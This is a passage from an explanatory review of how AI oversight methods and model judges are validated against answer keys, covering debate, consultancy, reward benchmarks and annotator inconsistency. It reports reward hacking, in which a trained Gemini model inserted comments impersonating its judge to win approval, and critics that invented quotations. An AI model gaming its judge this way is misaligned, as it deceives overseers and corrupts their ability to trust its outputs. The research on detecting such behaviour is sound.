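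An answer key may be right even when models unanimously disagree with it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that small models' unanimous answers on MedXpertQA, a very hard medical exam, were wrong 79% of the time. And in *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, all ten models rejected the official answer to a question about bullying. The official answer was that standing by while a classmate suffers is itself wrong, while the models preferred to ask the student to consider the other child's perspective. More expert checking would not settle which reply is better teaching.

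Official exams may have better answer keys. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compared Taiwanese exam questions that appeared more than once and found only two real conflicts between keys in 31,312 groups of duplicates. This shows that the keys are consistent, though an examiner who reuses a question may also reuse its wrong answer.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If it correctly answers 90% of the questions with correct keys, the wrong keys account for about a quarter of its recorded mistakes. If it correctly answers 99%, they account for about three quarters. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that most of the recorded errors on many nearly solved benchmarks came from wrong labels or bad questions. Comparing two strong judges on such a benchmark would mostly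 measure how often each one reproduced the key's errors.

### Simulated annotators

Researchers can also use a known answer to replace the annotators, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. The researcher picks a task with a known reward function, such as a game with a score. A program then compares two attempts and labels the one with the higher score as preferred. The learning system receives only these labels and has to infer the reward function from them.

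To imitate human error, a researcher can make the program choose at random, with better odds for the better option. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the true rewards. If A is better by one point, the program prefers it 73% of the time, and if A is better by three points, 95% of the time.

Because the true reward is known, the researcher can measure things that are impossible to measure with real preferences, such as how many comparisons a method needs and whether the trained system really does better or only scores higher with its reward model. The feedback is also cheap and repeatable, so the researcher can test every method with the same annotator.

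But the program never gets tired or distracted, misunderstands the instructions, answers late or clicks the same button to finish sooner. It also leaves out the disagreement between people who see the task differently. A researcher could add simulated fatigue to the program, but would have to guess how strong to make it. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of work.

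Under the formula, most errors also occur when the options are nearly equal. But real annotators can misjudge large differences too, and in the same direction every time.

Yue and Vance tested how much that matters by choosing which errors a grader made. They trained small models on 750 factual questions. An answer the grader accepted earned 1 point, one it rejected earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point. One grader accepted the 35% of wrong answers that fit an arbitrary rule. The models learned the particular mistakes that had earned points, but on new questions the grader would have accepted only 35 to 36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

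Systematic errors did far more damage. The training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that a small Llama model answered correctly. In one comparison, the researchers changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers. When the grader accepted them all, the trained model refused to answer 5% of the new questions about former states that it had previously got right, compared with 90% when the grader rejected them all. The model's overall refusal rate was only 6 to 8% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the problem.

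A simulated annotator that makes only random mistakes would therefore miss the kind of human error most likely to spread. Yue and Vance's method uses known answers better, because the researcher can copy a bias found in real annotators and measure what a model learns from it. Their experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, so the same bias might spread less in larger models or on other tasks.

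### Testing judges against correct answers

Developers can also use known answers to test the automated judges they use in place of people. JudgeBench, published by Tan and colleagues, contains pairs of replies to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One reply in each pair is objectively correct and the other is wrong, so a judge can't do well by preferring a pleasant style.

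RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to the test that Yeh and colleagues used to choose their "gold" models. In Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025), the judge usually has to pick one good reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and the researchers decided what was correct differently in each:

- For 160 prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked whether the reply complied.
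- For the 183 mathematics prompts, they took the majority answer from several models and then checked every item by hand.
- For the 475 factual prompts, two language models had to agree on whether a reply was accurate, and the researchers checked a sample.
- For the 450 safety prompts, they used written rules and GPT-4o, then checked every item by hand.
- For 495 prompts about staying on topic, they told a model to produce off-topic replies, and checked the method but not every reply.
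- For 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, they wrote and checked the answers themselves, with help from AI.

A program supplied the answer for less than a tenth of the benchmark. The factual part can contain any mistake the two models share, and the off-topic replies resemble planted errors. Malik and colleagues tried to leave out safety questions on which users might disagree, so a high safety score is weak evidence about harder cases.

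Scores on RewardBench 2 have risen quickly. The best model in the original 2025 results scored 84.1, and in *JudgeProfile* (2026) the open-weight model Kimi-K3 scored 94.4. Kimi-K3 also scored 93.5 on JudgeBench, but the two tests don't measure the same thing, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89.4 on RewardBench 2 and only 71.4 on JudgeBench.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. It compares seventeen judges, including GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a very cheap service that returns a verdict without reasoning. JEV scored within three points of GPT-6 when the answer was visible in the text, but about 12 points lower on JudgeBench, where the judge had to solve the problem first. In 69 disputed JudgeBench cases, human reviewers who did not know which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. JudgeBench is therefore partly a test of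 problem-solving, and a judge that does well on it may not be especially good at judging a eulogy or an apology.

#### Do the scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several replies and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, which makes sense because the benchmark task is also to pick one reply from several.

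The scores were less useful for predicting the results of RLHF. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Training could also go much worse, despite a high score, if the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained. Picking the top-ranked reward model is therefore a poor way to choose one for RLHF.

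Yue and Vance's results give another reason for caution. They trained models using graders that had the correct answers, and using a grader without them that rewarded whatever answer the untrained model gave most often. Having the correct answers improved accuracy on new questions by only about one answer in a hundred. Yet some judges that led to good overall results also trained the model to refuse questions about roughly 40% of the former capitals it could previously name. For this kind of training, the types of question a judge got wrong were more informative than its average accuracy, and a single benchmark score does not show which types those are.

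### Leaving out what nobody can check

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to test whether language models can apply a rubric reliably. Each of its 2,458 items pairs a long piece of AI work with one criterion, and the judge decides whether the work meets it. In one example, an AI assistant had been told to protect secret keys and not to tell the user about that rule. It refused to reveal a key but cited the rule as its reason. A model judge approved the response because the refusal was correct, although the criterion was about keeping the rule hidden.

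Before measuring the judges, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences, relied on missing information or combined several conditions. They removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They also tested several teams of annotators on a trial set and hired the most accurate one for each subject. The hired teams and a second group agreed on 90.4% of the final items, and the researchers settled the rest from the evidence.

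The best model judges then scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding work, using a measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. The human labelers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. This comparison slightly favors the labelers, because the final labels came from their answers. On these criteria, the best models are about as reliable as trained people.

Removing unclear criteria was reasonable, since no one can score a judge without a right answer, and it probably didn't change the average much. If the best judge had guessed on the missing 6%, its score on research reports would have dropped by less than three points. But the original datasets already favored clear criteria that people had validated, so much of the selection may have happened before Peng and colleagues began.

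The difference can be large when researchers keep the unclear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right on 98.1% of items where the labels nearly agreed, but on only 61.8% of ambiguous ones. The gold labels for ambiguous items are also less certain, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A model that scored 95% on RuVerBench won't necessarily be right 95% of the time when judging whether a reply is tactful.

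## How does the choice of ground truth change the verdict on an oversight method?

Researchers who test an oversight method need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. The researchers choose questions with known answers, usually from a published exam or benchmark.
2. They handicap the judge, for example by limiting the judge's time, hiding a document or using a weaker model.
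3. They let some judges use the method under test, and give others no help or a simpler kind.
4. They compare everyone's verdicts with the answer key, and the method with the higher score wins.

In the original sandwiching design, experts' judgments serve as the ground truth. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that they have succeeded. In the outer loop, the experts grade the result, and the researchers improve the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time without the outer loop, because no experts will be available to check an AI system that outperforms all of them.

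Their own trial was easier than this because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their approach was good enough to rely on. They were still overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Debate and consultancy

Most of these experiments test debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

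The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

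The early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that also appeared in the sandwiching trial. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Judges without enough time

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with each story. Hired writers had prepared a short argument for each answer and picked up to three snippets of the story as evidence. The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the snippets, and adding the arguments did not help.

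One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully chosen judges five minutes per judgment. Under rules that only mildly encouraged skipping questions, the judges were right 75% of the time without the arguments and 72% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

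Both groups in this second experiment saw the snippets, so it measured only what arguments add once someone has found the evidence. A judge with five minutes and the right snippets can often work out the answer, so the arguments can add little.

### Judges who cannot see the text

Michael and colleagues handicapped the judges differently, by hiding the story and showing them only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 made the arguments, debate had no advantage (78% with debate, 80% with consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

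In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

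More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Accuracy fell when debaters argued without verified quotations, since a debater can then invent a version of the story that the judge cannot check.

Both teams also used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the official answer. This made the answer key more reliable but excluded questions on which careful readers disagree.

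### What a handicap stands for

Each handicap represents a way a future AI system might be ahead of the people supervising it. A time limit represents an overseer who could check the AI's work but has too much of it to get through. A hidden text represents an overseer who hasn't read what the AI has read. A weak model acting as judge represents an overseer who can't follow the AI's reasoning.

Missing information, lack of expertise and poor judgment are different problems. Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to challenge a rent increase. If the tenant has never seen the lease, an adviser can fix that by quoting the clause that limits increases. If the tenant doesn't understand housing law, the quotation isn't enough, because a second adviser can reply that a newer law overrides the clause and the tenant can't tell who is right. A tenant who understands the law perfectly may still misjudge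 whether the money is worth a quarrel with the landlord.

The hidden-text experiments cover only the case where the judge lacks information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information. A genuine quotation is very useful in this case because the judge can understand it as well as the debaters can. When the judge lacks skill, the debaters have to break the problem into steps the judge can check, and some problems may not allow this. When the judge lacks good judgment, there may be no quotation or step that settles the matter.

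### Judges who lack skill

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models to judge stronger ones on many tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than when information was hidden, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

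*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether the solution is right. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and gives a verdict. The answer key comes from software tests for the programs and from a stored solution for the puzzles. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the first model defends its own solution without a critic.

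Debate helped on three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference on the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In one failed pairing, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. Measuring whether the critic is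 better than the judge also requires questions with known answers, so a developer who wants to use debate where no answers are known would have to assume that the critic is better there too.

### Training a model with debate

The experiments so far measure whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. If a developer uses those verdicts as rewards, training can also reward the model for arguments that fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the answer key to measure the results but not to train the model, except in one comparison run.

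In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. The model soon learned to win approval without being right. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. It then stayed near that peak instead of falling. That stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop the baseline's training.

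Researchers often summarize such results as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Debate training closes (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between its floor and its ceiling. For the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure is about 60%. The two figures are not comparable, because the first floor is a model that has already been trained and the second is a judge without any help.

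Debate needed a word limit to work. Without one, the critic won on almost every problem because its long critiques convinced the judge. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, though a short critique may leave out details the judge needs.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words. Critics then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Debate still beat the baseline when measured by final answers, but the same debates would have looked much worse if the researchers had scored whether the critics told the truth. Kenton and colleagues had not hoped for this behavior either, and they warn that results may differ for value judgments, where a judge has no objective answer to rely on.

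### The effect of the comparison

A method's advantage also depends on the baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares debate with both ordinary consultancy and double consultancy, where the judge reads a separate case for each of the two answers but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
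|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points on both sets of questions. Its lead over double consultancy is 3.7 points on the harder questions and almost nothing on the easier ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from hearing both sides rather than from letting them answer each other.

The rule that consultants must defend the wrong answer half the time matters too. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Since judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If a consultant argues for the right answer with probability h, the judge's expected accuracy is

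0.60 + 0.28h

This gives 74% when h is 0.5 and 84%, matching debate, when h is about 0.86. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, consultancy would score 85% and beat debate with the same judges and answer key. Judges who knew the consultant's record would probably trust it more, which would raise the average further but make the remaining false answers harder to catch.

In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, as a deployed model would, which makes it a harder baseline to beat when the model is usually right. Oversight is meant to catch the cases where the model is wrong, and an average over all questions can hide how well a method does this. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. But debate improved the verdicts when the overseen model was wrong and made them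 worse when it was right. Anyone choosing between the two methods needs the results for both cases, as well as an idea of how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories in QuALITY are fiction, so judges could hardly guess the answers in advance. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45 and 55%. Real overseers usually start with an opinion and often know what the model has already said.

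In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position. They told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading them helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

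In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read the model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their accuracy was about 74%, and a list of research questions suggested by the model did not improve it. Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers, scored 73%. The comparison is rough with so few people, but seeing answers from a model that was right three quarters of the time seems to have improved accuracy very little.

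Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from Bowman and colleagues' trial. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of the participants' success came from answering on their own when they knew the answer and copying the chatbot when they didn't.

A rough calculation supports this. Unaided participants got 57% of the four-option exam questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43%. The chatbot was also right 57% of the time when asked directly. Copying it on the remaining questions would give

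0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

and the participants actually scored 75%. This assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the chatbot does equally well on the others. It doesn't prove that participants followed the strategy, but they would not have needed any skill at spotting the chatbot's mistakes to get their score. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72% and participants scored 77%, so they may have done more there, such as checking quotations against the text.

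The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is supposed to handle. Researchers can't distinguish this kind of success from real oversight with only an answer key. They also need to know what the judges and the model would each have answered alone.

Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for the influence of an answer that the overseer knows or can guess. For example, an employee deciding whether a new model is safe may already know that the model describes itself as safe and that the company hopes to release it. A method that works for judges without an opinion may do worse in this situation. Prior beliefs are not always decisive, though. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates on unfamiliar science made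 people more accurate.

### When the answer key picks the wrong winner

All these comparisons assume that the answer key is right, but a wrong key can mislead. Suppose two judges answer 100 two-option questions, and the key is wrong on ten of them.

| Questions | Answer key | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right |
| 85 | right | right | right |
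| **Truly right** | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| **Score against the key** | | 85 | 100 |

Judge A is right more often than Judge B but scores 15 points lower. A loses a mark on each of the ten questions where the answer key is wrong, while B makes the same mistakes as the key and gets a perfect score. If A and B were people using two different oversight methods, researchers relying on these scores would recommend the worse method.

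With two options per question, the score is

score = 1 − a − e + 2b

where a is how often the judge is wrong, e is how often the key is wrong, and b is how often both are wrong about the same question. For Judge A this is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.85. For Judge B it is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 1.

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, b is a × e. A true difference between two judges then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so with 10% of the key wrong, a 10-point lead looks like 8 points, and the better judge still scores higher. The gap between the floor and the ceiling shrinks by the same factor, so the share of the gap recovered doesn't change.

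Errors in the answer key can shift the measured difference between two methods by at most twice the key's error rate. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, the shift can reach 20 points, enough to turn method A's true lead of 5 points into a measured deficit of 15. A measured lead of more than twice the error rate therefore can't be due to errors in the key alone. In Michael and colleagues' study, debate led consultancy by 10 points. For key errors to account for that whole lead, at least 5% of the answers would have to be wrong, and nearly all of those errors would have to favor debate.

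The debaters in that study rated about 3% of the official answers as wrong or probably wrong, and another 10% as completely debatable. An illusion is therefore possible but unlikely. Bad questions accounted for 13% of the judges' recorded errors in debates and only 4% in consultancies, which suggests that they hurt debate slightly more. However, the researchers looked for bad questions only where the judge had disagreed with the key, so they would have missed every mistake like Judge B's.

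They also told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. On a faulty question, the best strategy was to work out what mistake the writer had made, and Judge B would have been following the instructions perfectly. Michael and colleagues point out that when someone asks an AI system a real question, there is no marked answer to guess, so the debaters have to find out what the person means and why they are asking.

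Small leads are much easier to overturn. The two-point difference between the peaks in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment would hold in the worst case only if the answer key were wrong on about 1% of problems or fewer. The worst case is unlikely there, because independent mistakes in long calculations rarely match.

Software tests create a more realistic danger. If a critic finds a real bug that the tests don't cover and the judge rejects the program, the judge is right but is scored as wrong, so debate looks worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues read debates about problems from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, found cases where the tests did not match the task, and built a corrected version of the benchmark.

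Researchers can protect a comparison from errors in the answer key without checking the whole key. If two methods give the same verdict on a question, that question adds the same amount to both scores, whatever the key contains, so experts need to recheck only the questions on which the methods differ. In the example, they would recheck 15 questions and find that Judge A was right on ten and Judge B on five. Researchers have to try both methods on the same questions for this to work, with different judges so that nobody sees a question twice.

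### The case for using known answers

The best defense of testing oversight methods on questions with known answers is that without those answers, nobody could show that a method had failed. On tasks that nobody can check, researchers can easily measure the judges' approval, confidence and agreement with one another, but all of these can improve while the verdicts get worse.

When Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive, judges accepted the consultants' answers more often but were right less often. In the debates, the same kind of persuasion made judges more accurate. A developer who tracked only how often the experts won would have seen success in both settings, and would have needed the answer key to see the difference. The baseline in the Gemini experiment would also have looked successful to anyone who tracked only the reward.

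An answer key with some errors can still reveal a large drop in accuracy. If 5% of its answers are wrong, each measured accuracy is off by at most 5 points, so the errors can account for at most 10 points of a 20-point drop. The same key would be nearly useless for choosing between two good methods that are two points apart.

Even when the correct answers are known, an oversight method's failure applies only to the conditions tested. If researchers had abandoned debate after the experiments with time limits, they would not have found that it helps judges who can't see the text.

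## What can be validated when a question has no single right answer?

When two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong according to the answer key. But on many questions people ask chatbots, both may have good reasons for their answers, or neither may have much of an opinion.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his mother into a care home. The chatbot lists the main considerations but won't recommend either choice. The developer asks several annotators whether the reply is helpful, and they split. There are at least five possible reasons:

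- An annotator finds the reply helpful but clicks the wrong button.
- The instructions don't define "helpful", so one annotator takes it to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.
- An annotator has no opinion about how chatbots should handle family decisions but has to click something.
- An annotator has never considered the matter and forms an opinion on the spot. The reply seems balanced today and might seem evasive tomorrow.
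- Two annotators have long held opposite views about whether an adviser should recommend anything in such cases.

These five cases call for different remedies. A second look corrects the slip, and better instructions fix the misunderstanding. The developer should discard the answer from the annotator with no opinion and treat the improvised one as weak evidence. Only the two people with settled views disagree about how a chatbot should behave. A majority vote treats all five cases the same way, and so does Dawid and Skene's method, which counts every departure from the estimated answer as an error.

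Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made the best-known case against this practice in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). When they had medical texts labeled, disagreement often meant that a sentence was hard to interpret or that the categories overlapped. They called it a myth that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. Stricter guidelines, they argued, can suppress disagreement without making the sentence any clearer. They proposed keeping the full distribution of labels as data.

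The spread is useful only if the developer can tell what caused it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two faults a question can have. A question is ambiguous if it lacks context, such as whether the son has already made up his mind. It is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "helpful". Rewriting the question can reduce both faults, but not the spread caused by annotators who have no opinion.

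### Absent and improvised opinions

Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude. They have studied non-attitudes since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions at different times. On several political issues, the answers were only weakly related, as if many people had chosen at random.

Constructed preferences are a less extreme case. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Such answers still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone would choose reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it.

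They looked for both problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talk with chatbots and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful various prompts are. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

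Both figures probably overstate the problem. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, while its partner asks for days of abuse with injuries. An annotator who rated the second 20 points higher did what the researchers expected, but still counts toward the 35.7%. According to the researchers' more detailed classification, this happened about 106 times, and counting those cases as consistent lowers the rate to about 20%. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, so in the others the annotator may have liked one reply better.

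The other three pairs in PluriHarms are a better test because, in the researchers' judgment, the prompts in each pair are the same request in different words. Across these three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two prompts about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. About 24% of annotators changed their rating of the reactor prompts by more than 30 points, but only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the differences well.

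#### The 44 repeated items

To find the reasons for the inconsistencies in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They assigned each case to one of four categories.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
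| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection received 63 and 85 |

These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers included only inconsistent cases. They also don't support the worry that people lack opinions on moral questions. All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or small talk such as greetings and thanks. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled preference.

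This pattern follows largely from their rules, which reserved "non-attitude" for content on which they thought a preference was implausible. They acknowledge that an absent opinion and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. The scores for "Hello" may also have a more mundane explanation. PRISM begins each conversation by showing replies from several models side by side, so an annotator could have used the scale to rank the replies, and might have ranked the same greeting first one time and last another.

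### Does consistency show who is right?

The 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators would be alarming if those annotators had contradicted themselves about the same prompts. But people in PluriHarms never rated an identical prompt twice, so the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

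inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

A value near 0 means the person rates everything in a theme alike, and a value of 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Annotators with values below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are biased toward leniency.

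The measure can also label annotators inconsistent because they distinguish between prompts on the same theme. Suppose someone rates ten prompts, five about weapons and five about cooking. Two of the weapons prompts come from people planning an attack, and the other three from novelists and museum visitors. One annotator rates every weapons prompt 90 and every cooking prompt 10. These ratings don't vary within either theme, so the measure treats this annotator as perfectly consistent. A second annotator rates the two dangerous prompts 90 and the other eight 10. These ratings vary more within the weapons theme than in random groups of prompts, so the measure treats this annotator as inconsistent.

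The first annotator's average rating is 50 and the second's is 26. This matches the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found, in which the "consistent" person judges more harshly. But neither annotator here is unstable, and the second, who is more lenient, seems to have read more carefully. A developer who removed the second annotator would get a stricter model and might mistake the change for cleaner data.

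The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret because they come from small simulated panels. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came from only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came from only the less consistent half. Small panels can disagree even without this filtering. If 60% of annotators would call a prompt harmful, two random panels of five reach different verdicts 43% of the time. The baseline for judging the 17 changes is the number that occur between random panels.

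Repeating the same prompts would measure stability properly, but it wouldn't show who is right. An annotator who rates every prompt 100 would appear more consistent than one who reconsiders and corrects a bad judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person can consistently apply an odd interpretation of the criteria, and leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce better reward models.

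#### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistencies in ratings are systematic, so they don't average out across many people. Their best evidence is the reactor example, in which about 90 people rated both versions of a prompt, giving one an average of 80 and the other 65. If the two versions are equally dangerous, hiring more annotators would only make the estimate of the wording's effect more precise.

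Another objection is that existing statistical models already let the amount of noise vary by person and item. The researchers agree that such models could fit the data, but they argue that a single noise term would still not distinguish answers that contain no information from answers that are informative as long as the wording stays the same. The developer should discard the first kind and ask a better question for the second.

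The researchers argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. They also couldn't predict inconsistency from age, education, politics or other traits, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting people with particular traits.

They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that human feedback may matter less as developers train more on tasks that a program can check, but say it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF data or how much they affect finished models.

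### When more than one answer is reasonable

Some annotators have a clear opinion that the interface won't let them express. They may think two ratings are both reasonable but have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this affects the selection of AI judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that more than one rating of an item is reasonable under the instructions.

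Forced choice requires a rater to give one answer, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Raters can instead be allowed to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which produces a response set. A question with two options has three possible response sets, since a rater can mark either option or both.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the recorded answers into three parts:

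O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who would mark each response set if they worked carefully. E describes how mistakes, such as overlooking an option, change those sets. F describes how raters pick a single answer from their set. O is the resulting share of each forced answer, and it is usually all the developer sees.

#### One comment, two judges

Suppose someone posts a photo of a collapsed cake and a friend comments, "Nice work, genius." A developer wants an AI judge that rates such comments the way people do. Two candidate models each rate the comment many times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. For now, assume that nobody makes slips.

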